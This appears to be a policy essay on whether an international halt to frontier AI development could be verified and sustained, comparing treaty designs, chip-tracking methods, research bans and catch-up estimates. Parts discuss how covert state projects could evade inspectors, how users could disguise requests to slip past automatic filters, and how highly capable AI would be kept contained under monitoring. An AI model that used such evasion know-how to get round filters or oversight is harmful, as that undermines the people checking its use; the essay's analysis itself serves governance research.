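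The decade applies only to a country starting from nothing. One that had hidden a large stock of chips could begin at once, and its stock would be worth more because everyone else had given theirs up. Krueger concedes that any such effort would miss some chips. He also thinks the plan becomes less effective with time, as chips accumulate and open-weight models get more powerful.

Scher and colleagues considered removing chips but decided against it. They think governments can track chips and check how people use them, so they doubt the extra time justifies switching everything off. Their choice therefore depends heavily on how well verification works, more so than Krueger's.

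### Plan A

The third design would let AI keep improving under joint control. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A's first steps resemble those in MIRI's draft. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries declare their computing power, pause all new training, and then move their chips to data centres that each side can audit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project estimates governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Auditors at the factories would make sure that new chips went to the approved sites.

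After that the plans diverge. Under Plan A, companies resume training more capable models in the early 2030s, up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause again, at AI about as able as the best human experts. Guards, restricted networks and constant monitoring keep these systems inside their data centres while the companies work on alignment. Businesses keep using AI throughout, and the project expects the economy to grow by more than 100% in some years. Plan A is a managed slowdown with two pauses, and it forbids superintelligence until researchers are confident they can align it.

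The two plans also differ on publishing research. Scher and colleagues would forbid people to publish prohibited methods, whereas Plan A relies on companies making their research public. One advantage of openness, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that people could learn which developments were frightening and stop them. The drawback is that people working on a secret project could read the research too.

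The AI Futures Project thinks such a project would still be slow. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips and used them to build military AI. This is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. The estimate depends on finding nearly all the chips, and a country that hid 5% instead would have more than three times as much computing power.

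Open defection would be faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal broke down, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. A failed deal would add little risk if extinction were 99% likely anyway, but it could make things much worse if the risk were 10% and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept progress gradual.

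The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, an essay critical of the plan, says American data centres would go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. It argues that being easy to attack doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with interests of their own. If an attack succeeded, the defector would lose most of its chips and have to restart with whatever it had hidden, but if the attack failed, the defector would have far more computing power than anyone has today.

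*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the further objection that Plan A has no real procedure for making decisions. This matters more for Plan A than it would for MIRI's draft, because the United States and China would have to keep agreeing on when to raise the ceiling. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues if they disagree.

The AI Futures Project is open to either design. On 1 December 2026, Lifland (2026) responded to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommending a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. The two countries would then negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

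### Which tools already exist

Governments already have most of what they would need to find large data centres and control chip sales: satellites, export controls, company records, and inspectors with experience from nuclear and chemical treaties. Closing a chip factory requires no new technology. The main gaps are in checking what chips are doing without constant access to them, finding small clusters, and detecting banned research.

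The most important missing tool is tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat in secret. They had seen no significant progress more than a year after that estimate, so they counted the full two to five years from late 2025. Fitting the monitoring to existing chips might take another one or two years. Weaker versions could be ready within months.

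Monitoring equipment installed around the chips might be ready sooner. *Introducing Plan A* gives a timeline of one to two years for the technology its plan needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to check computations without revealing secrets. A similar, more recent proposal, *If you can't trust then verify*, warns that "many pieces still need extensive work".

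MIRI's draft could take effect before these devices are ready, but it would be more intrusive without them. A country that joined today would have to either let foreign inspectors stay in its data centres or keep its AI chips switched off.

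## Whether a halt could be verified

Step 4 of the argument is that no unsolved research problem stands in the way of a halt. That step is false if people still have to invent some of the methods for checking a halt, even if every government wants one.

How much people still have to invent differs between chips and research, and for chips it depends on how much access inspectors get.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the chip problem into two tasks. Inspectors have to establish that the work a country declares happened as described and followed the rules, and that there was no undeclared work, either on chips they know about or at sites they don't.

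### What makes large computing sites visible

Frontier AI chips depend on a few suppliers. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips require, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think governments could track new chips as the draft treaty requires. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't currently feasible because it would be too large and complicated.

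Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of very large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips.

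The largest data centres are easy to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, software for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample. One test is limited evidence, though intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and a government could deliberately make even a large site harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of chip verification most likely to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

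If inspectors tracked every new chip once an agreement began, they would only have to find the chips already hidden by then. That is a reason to start registering chips well before anyone agrees to a halt.

### Which chip methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how soon governments could use dozens of verification methods. They assumed they were checking a state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade detection. The table gives their estimates for the main methods.

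| Method | What it would show | Readiness, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Who should have which chips | Ready (under a year) |
| Inspectors counting chips at declared sites | That the chips are there | Ready (under a year) |
| Switching chips off | That nobody is using them | Ready (under a year) |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups can't train a large model together | Ready (under a year) |
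| Comparing power use and network traffic with a pattern recorded during approved work | That the chips are still doing approved work | Nearly ready (under two years) |
| Timing signals to locate chips | Roughly where each chip is | In development (two to four years) |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | That the work happened as described | In development (one to five years) |
| Secure monitoring devices beside the chips | What the chips are doing, without revealing secrets | In development (two to five years) |
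| Telling training from inference by outside measurements alone | What kind of work the chips are doing | Speculative |

The estimate for locating chips now looks pessimistic for some purposes. A signal can't travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server limits how far away it can be. Avellar and Grunewald, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), think the United States could introduce such checks within about a year to enforce its export controls. But a superpower would be harder to stop than smugglers, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand a superpower's attacks.

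Even an established method such as on-site inspection can fail. In 2026 an indictment accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the alleged scheme included deceiving inspectors. They still rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but recommend that inspectors confirm that the equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them round.

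Rerunning declared work is more complicated. A developer records the code, data and settings of a training run and saves copies of the model along the way. Inspectors choose a stretch between two saved copies, repeat it in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. They then add up the confirmed work and check that the site's chips had too little capacity left over for a banned training run.

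This becomes harder as sites get larger. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If inspectors accounted for 95% of that, the unexplained 5% would be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same 5% would be more than sixty times the limit, so inspectors would have to account for over 99.9% of the work. Slow connections would help by making it hard to combine the unexplained time into one large run.

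The estimates in the table are two years old, so the shortest should have passed by now if serious work had begun immediately. More recent papers don't suggest that the problems have been solved. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, but they expected that cheaters could probably evade monitoring in or beside the chips until research made substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a major machine learning conference, proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, and says AI verification has "recently emerged as a research agenda."

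Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how the United States and China could check on each other, using approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper published by the Safe AI Forum, an AI safety organisation, on 24 November 2026. They say the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding practical arrangements will take further research and testing. So step 4 is false for any halt that relies on the unfinished methods.

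### Inspectors instead of new technology

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't have to wait for these inventions. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes, and inspectors could use AI to search it. They could also question employees and examine the hardware. The essay concludes that a global slowdown is "just a question of political will."

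Scher and Thiergart accept part of this argument. They write that giving inspectors access can often substitute for technology, since an inspector who can read the code doesn't need a special device to work out what the chips are doing.

This is convincing for companies that both governments know about, which do most frontier development. One difficulty is that inspectors would learn a rival's most valuable AI secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states could steal most of these anyway. But Carlsmith, discussing how an international body might approve new AI development, expects national security officials to find such sharing very hard to accept, because anything a rival learned could help the rival's secret projects. A halt would ease this problem a little because companies would stop producing new methods, but they would still have the old ones to protect.

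Governments may also refuse to open military sites. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that some AI chips may be in sensitive military data centres, and that rivals would want to check military sites even if there were no chips there. I don't think a defender of step 4 can rescue the claim by saying that this refusal is a political choice and so only political will is missing.

A government can sincerely want a halt and still have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of its military bases. It could sign an agreement if a device could confirm what its chips were doing without revealing anything else, but nobody has finished building such a device.

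The draft treaty's fallback is to switch the chips off. This would avoid most of these difficulties, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power without seeing any code, but it would also end the safe uses of AI that a halt is supposed to preserve.

A halt would be much harder to verify if somebody had already trained a dangerous model. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. Barnett adds that a country could delete such a model and still be unable to prove that no copies remained.

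### Checking research

Ideas are easier to hide than data centres. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking a ban on research and groups them by target:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, advance review of research plans |
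| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what people use models for |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping unpublished methods and research-capable models from spreading |

Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work fairly easily, but most of the checks on chip use need significant research first. AI review of code is somewhere in between, because companies already use AI to look for bugs and security flaws, but inspectors would have to be sure they were seeing all the relevant code and nobody could trick the AI reviewing it. Scher notes that five of the 28 methods aren't verification in the usual sense. One example is having leaders publicly order their officials to obey the ban.

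The main difficulty is that some research needs very little computing power. In 2025, Peter Barnett studied the innovations behind two major models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Scher calls this amount "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

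Both figures are also below the limits that Scher and colleagues set for unmonitored clusters and undeclared training runs. Even a perfect register of larger clusters would therefore miss much of this research, and inspectors would have to watch the researchers.

Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier development. Governments could plausibly interview that many people, but interviews would help less if AI systems took over the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. They are easier to copy than human experts and harder to detect, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

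Supporters of a halt can reply that a promising idea is a long way from a better frontier model. Developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones, and that some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. People doing secret research would therefore eventually want a large cluster, and most large clusters would have inspectors. Scher proposes checking the training runs on those clusters for new methods relevant to frontier AI. This is a good answer to academics working alone or small groups without much money, but not to a government with a hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest case.

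Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help expose violations even if inspectors haven't found the chips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A ban would also discourage many people who would never have been caught. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

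### How the chances of detection add up

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely these methods are to expose a covert project, but we can work out what a given chance would achieve. Suppose monitors have an independent chance d of finding a project each year. The chance that they miss it for n years is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 10%, a project has a 73% chance of staying hidden for three years. If d is 40%, the chance is 22%.

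In a simple model of whistleblowing, d could take either value. Suppose each person working on a project has a 1% chance per year of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is about 40% for a project with 50 people and 10% for a project with ten. So a government that could replace most of its researchers with AI systems would be much harder to catch. But combining weak detection methods makes discovery more likely. Four independent methods, each with a 12% chance per year of finding a project, would together have a 40% chance.

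The formula is probably too optimistic, because a project that survives its first year is likely to be better hidden than average. Suppose half of all covert projects had a 70% yearly chance of discovery and the other half had a 10% chance. The average chance of discovery in the first year would still be 40%, but 38% of the projects would survive three years, rather than the 22% the formula gives.

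A moderate chance of discovery may be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a government would gain G from a secret project that stayed hidden for three years and lose L if others found it. If the yearly chance of discovery, d, is 10%, the government should expect to lose by cheating only if L is more than about 2.7 times G. If d is 40%, L has to be only about 0.28 times G. But a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance will put G very high, and other countries may struggle to impose a large penalty on the United States or China. Deterrence is unnecessary for a government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, because it would see nothing to gain from cheating.

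Verification also has to reassure the countries that comply, and weak monitoring provides little reassurance even when it finds nothing. Suppose the United States initially thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a secret project. Three years without a discovery should lower that estimate to about 15% if monitoring has a 10% chance of detecting such a project each year, or to 5% if it has a 40% chance.

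### The surveillance needed for high confidence

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use checks on computing power to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world. He is much less hopeful about verifying a halt to research. The United States might become confident that China was not building new data centres, but ruling out a secret state research effort using whatever chips had escaped monitoring would be much harder. Carlsmith argues that becoming highly confident that no such project existed anywhere would take an "extremely scary" surveillance apparatus, much scarier than the one needed to monitor chips.

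Some of the mechanisms on Scher's list show why. They include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secured workplaces where people can't bring their own phones, and lie detectors, though scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. If interviews and lie detectors wrongly flagged 1% of 50,000 researchers each year, investigators would have to look into 500 innocent people annually. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

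The objection is weaker if governments accept moderate confidence. Protecting whistleblowers intrudes very little on anyone else, and interviewing researchers is much less intrusive than recording everything they do. These measures would probably miss some small projects, which matters more if such a project could build something dangerous quickly. If a project had a 40% chance of being discovered each year, it would have a 60% chance of staying hidden for one year but less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for ten.

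## How capability would spread during a halt

A covert project with 1% of the leader's computing power poses little threat while a frontier model takes thousands of chips to train. But algorithmic progress lowers the number of chips needed for the same capability every year, so a fixed training limit becomes less effective and a covert project can do more with the chips it has hidden.

Suppose the leading developer halts, and a rival that breaks the rules has a fraction f of the leader's compute. Suppose also that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor r each year. After t years, each of the rival's chips does the work of rᵗ chips at the start, so the rival matches the halted leader when f × rᵗ = 1. Solving for t gives

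t = ln(1/f) / ln(r)

If r is 3, a rival with 10% of the leader's compute catches up in about 2.1 years, and one with 1% catches up in about 4.2 years. Carlsmith uses a slightly slower rate and gets a little over two years and about four and a half years, respectively.

A covert project could plausibly have 1% of the computing power relevant to AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, about 99% of that computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Kokotajlo argues that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is reasonable for Plan A, where the open projects keep improving for much of the time. In a full halt the open projects stop improving, so the covert project only has to reach the level at which they stopped.

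Better methods would also weaken the draft treaty's cap on unmonitored clusters. 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. After four years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to lower it from 16 chips to about one within two and a half years. Eventually they would have to monitor consumer computers too, which Scher and colleagues don't want.

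A rival that catches up with the halted leader may still be far from building a dangerous model. If a dangerous model would take 100 times the leader's compute, a rival with 1% of the leader's compute would need methods 10,000 times as efficient, which would take 8.4 years to develop at the same rate. A halt can therefore stay effective for longer if governments stop development further below the danger level.

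### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every 8.4 months is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people often round to three. Given the uncertainty in that interval alone, a rival with 1% of the compute would take anywhere from 2.5 to 7.9 years to catch up.

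Ho and colleagues also studied only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, for example by training models to reason before answering. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* covers both stages and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

In December 2025, Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* took a more direct approach. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the smallest amount of training compute anyone had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell 16× or about 60× a year, depending on how he averaged the levels. After considering other evidence, he estimated 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. As one check, he compared two models from the Chinese company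 Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

Other evidence supports a lower rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested older and newer methods in small experiments and extrapolated the results to larger training runs. Epoch AI converts the paper's findings into an improvement of about 2.2× a year. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

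| Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20× | 9 months | 18 months |

None of these estimates is very reliable. Scher's rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method to check its main results and got a median of around 10×, but called the method "quite unreliable". The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected to Scher's figure partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and partly because reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer questions, which training compute doesn't include. Shah still agreed that 3× was too low for catching up with an existing model. When the two forecast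 the next year's fall for one capability level, Scher's central estimate was 20× and Shah's was about 13×.

So 10× or more a year looks like a better guess than 3× for how quickly a rival could match an existing model. But a rival catching up can train its model on the outputs of a better one, which the leader couldn't do. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A covert project could learn from existing models until it matched them, but after that it would have nothing better to copy. If a rival with 1% of the leader's compute caught up at 20× a year and then improved at 3× a year, it would match the halted leader in a year and a half. It would need another 4.2 years to build a model that would originally have taken 100 times the leader's compute.

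Work by Gundlach and colleagues is another reason to expect slower progress during a halt. They found that the most important improvements help more in larger training runs. In one comparison, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older network design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as developers use more compute. A halt would stop compute from growing, so it would also prevent much of this progress.

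I would not rely heavily on the result from Gundlach and colleagues, because they ran their experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP, extrapolated to 10²³, and did not cover better data or post-training. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The draft treaty would also allow supervised runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is large enough for scale-dependent improvements to matter.

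The formula leaves out the followers' dependence on the leader and any growth in their own compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes both in an economic model of two rival countries. In its main example, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause. By the end of the second year, a follower that had kept to the agreement until then could catch up in 5.7 months. These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates for real countries, but they show why the draft treaty lets governments cap chip production as well as training.

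### What a research ban would change

All these catch-up times assume that people carry on improving their methods. If a ban reduced research effort to a fraction e of its former level, and progress slowed in proportion, the formula would become

t = ln(1/f) / (e × ln(r))

If research effort (e) is 10%, the high end of Scher's guess of 1–10%, and r is 3, a rival with 10% of the leader's compute would need 21 years to catch up, and one with 1% would need 42. At 1% effort, the rival with 1% of the compute would need about 420 years. Whether a halt lasts a few years or a few generations depends mostly on the research restrictions, because cutting research effort to a tenth multiplies the catch-up time by ten, while raising r from 3 to 10 roughly halves it.

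Scher says his guess depends on how credible the enforcement is. It is also a guess about total effort, whereas the danger comes from whoever ignores the ban. A government that cheated might keep most of its researchers working. It would lose everyone else's published ideas, but its progress might fall by much less than 90%. Inspectors would also struggle to catch small experiments.

Nobody knows whether progress would fall in proportion to effort either. Research often has diminishing returns, because people pursue the best ideas first and duplicate one another's work. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of progress. If total effort worked the same way, cutting it to a tenth would slow progress only about threefold, and the rival with 1% of the compute would catch up in 13 years rather than 42. At Epoch AI's rate of 10× a year, catching up would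 take about six years.

On the other hand, past progress needed a rapidly growing workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT came out. If developers needed that growth just to maintain the pace, a small, secretive group might make less progress than its share of the effort suggests. It also could not publish its work or recruit openly. A range of six to 42 years seems fairer than any single figure, but it still assumes that governments enforce the ban well enough to cut effort by 90%.

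A sudden advance could shorten the 42 years further, to 24 if it were another sevenfold jump like the transformer. Scher and colleagues are especially worried that such an advance would come without warning, because governments could see a steady trend weakening the agreement and respond, but might not notice a breakthrough until somebody had used it.

Today's AI is built with deep learning, which uses large neural networks. A different approach might need far less compute from the start, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not be robust to one. In an online discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a commenter thought a small laboratory was unlikely to find such an approach, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That is a good reason to doubt that small laboratories can do much with current methods, but it is weak evidence about an approach nobody has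 tried.

Carlsmith thinks algorithmic progress could be fatal to a pause lasting decades, but probably not to one lasting a few years. He suggests rules that tighten compute limits over time. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, governments would have to lower the 10²⁴ limit to about 10²² within four years. The draft treaty now lets people train models below 10²² without telling anyone, so inspectors would have to deal with many more developers.

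### Yudkowsky's route to a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a similar argument in 2022. He wrote that people could not simply "decide not to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can) because "GPUs are everywhere" (the chips most developers use to train AI) and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. He expected that two years after the first developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. If the strongest developers all held back, he argued, they would only delay the point when someone with much less computing power could do it.

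The formula gives about two years for a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power. But "everywhere" is misleading if large data centres hold 99% of the relevant computing power. Governments could control most of it at first, and Yudkowsky's argument becomes stronger later, as the remaining 1% becomes more useful.

In 2022 Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, a worldwide stop to progress in both hardware and software. The next year he argued for trying to bring about something like it. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, he replied in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that this was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would track every GPU sold, lower the limit on training compute as methods improved, and be willing to bomb a data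 centre that broke the rules.

Yudkowsky had not become more hopeful about alignment, but he took some hope from hearing from friends that people outside the industry, when they first learned about the risk of extinction, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI. He did not conclude that stopping would be easy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, compares the effort humanity could make with the Second World War, for which, as Carlsmith recounts, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument therefore works better against voluntary restraint than against a halt. It shows that the strongest developers can't solve the problem just by stopping, and that a halt has to cover chips, methods and everyone who might use them.

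### Models that have already spread

Some capability has already spread too far for a halt to recover. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a capability index.

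On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models were also two to six months behind when they came out. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was 130 days behind.

The true gap is probably somewhat larger. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found a gap of 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on tests with private ones. That difference suggests some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on new problems.

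Even with a ten-month gap, governments that waited until a closed model had clearly become dangerous would have less than a year before anyone with enough hardware could download a comparable one. In practice they might have only three or four months, and the draft treaty gives countries 120 days just to find and move their chips. A halt would stop new open-weight releases, but a covert project could start from the copies people already had, or use them to produce training data or help with its research.

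### Why a late halt is harder

Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues want development to halt well before that point, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities.

A halt could get much harder even before anyone has a model capable of taking over. Scher and colleagues also want to stop before AI can automate a substantial part of AI research, since better algorithms could make up for the limits on hardware. Scher points out that once AI can do that much of the research, a covert project would need only chips, rather than both chips and expert researchers.

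AI assistance could also undo the effect of a research ban. Suppose a ban cut the number of researchers to a tenth, but AI made each remaining researcher ten times as productive. Progress would return to its old speed, and the rival with 1% of the leader's compute would catch up in 4.2 years rather than 42. Even a threefold boost would shorten the 42 years to 14.

Scher lists several ways to stop people from using AI for banned research:

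- Chips could be restricted to running models on an approved list.
- Automatic filters could look for banned research in what users ask and what models answer.
- A rule could limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data, so that the model would be worse at AI research.

All of these measures have serious drawbacks. Nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so officials might approve one that was more useful for research than they realised. The closest precedent for restricting chips to approved models is copy protection for films and software, which has a poor record. Users can disguise a request to get it past a filter. The limit on code would make new models less useful to ordinary programmers and would not affect models that can already program. None of the measures would work on chips that inspectors had not found. A halt that begins later therefore has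 to interfere more with existing uses of AI, which a halt is supposed to protect.

### How close AI is to automating AI research

AI already does a good deal of research work under human direction. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra in his paper and to write its simulation code. Scher said he had "substantial help from Claude" with his analysis of catch-up progress. Both were small projects, far from training a frontier model, but a covert research project might look roughly like them, with a few people, capable AI assistants and not many chips.

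Scher wrote in mid-2026 that AI companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' work, and he expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. The forecasts that Scher and colleagues collected in 2025 range from 2028 to 2033 for the automation of AI research. Much more dangerous AI may follow soon after. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan uses, developers going at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

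The main evidence on the other side is that people still matter to the research. Gan directed the AI's work and checked all of it, and Scher says humans remain important at the frontier companies. Even with automated researchers, a project would still need chips to run experiments. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of chips limits frontier research, but it should limit a covert project more than a leading company, because the project would have to divide a small stock between running its AI researchers and testing their ideas.

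Epoch AI describes the same uncertainty about whether automated research would accelerate itself. Better AI would do better research and so produce better AI, but new ideas also get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or fizzles out depends on how much improvement each increase in research effort brings. It speeds up if these returns are greater than 1 on the scale researchers use, and existing estimates fall both above and below 1. Epoch AI thinks some of these estimates underestimate how fast methods improve, and correcting for this would make acceleration more likely. It thinks most of them also ignore how much past improvements depended on larger training runs, and correcting for that would make acceleration less likely.

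Even without runaway progress, a covert project could undermine a halt. If AI made the project's researchers even a few times as productive, that could cancel much of the delay that a research ban was supposed to provide. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI can already give this kind of partial help or is close to it, though it doesn't show that AI can run a frontier research programme alone. MIRI's claim that its agreement would be sufficient "if implemented today" was therefore easier to defend in November 2025 than it is now.

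## Whether what remains is a coordination problem

Suppose that a halt would work as designed, so that inspectors could verify it and hidden projects would not catch up. Step 4 of the argument says that all that remains is then to get everyone to refrain. That could involve any of three tasks:

- assuring parties who all want to stop that the others will stop too;
- persuading parties who doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping;
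- compelling parties who refuse.

Assurance is the only coordination problem in the strict sense, because it is the only case in which all the parties already want everyone to stop. A government that expects superintelligence to be safe disagrees that a halt is needed, so its refusal isn't a coordination failure. Inspections can reassure a government that wants a halt, but they give one that doubts the danger no reason to join. Threats might get that government to join, but they could also start a war.

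### Carlsmith's example

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Carlsmith thinks this comparison can make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. One country thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence and a 60% chance if its rival does, perhaps because it trusts its own safety work more. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is 10%.

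Carlsmith doesn't assign values to the outcomes in which humanity survives, so suppose that extinction is worth 0, a surviving world that you lead is worth 1, one that your rival leads is worth 0.4, and one that neither of you dominates is worth 0.7. If you both hold back, your expected value is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If you both rush and are equally likely to finish first, it is 0.33, the average of 0.5 if you finish first and 0.16 if your rival does.

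| Your expected value | Your rival holds back | Your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.33 |

In this table, your best choice is to do whatever your rival does. If your rival faces the same payoffs, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for hares if they expect their partners to leave.

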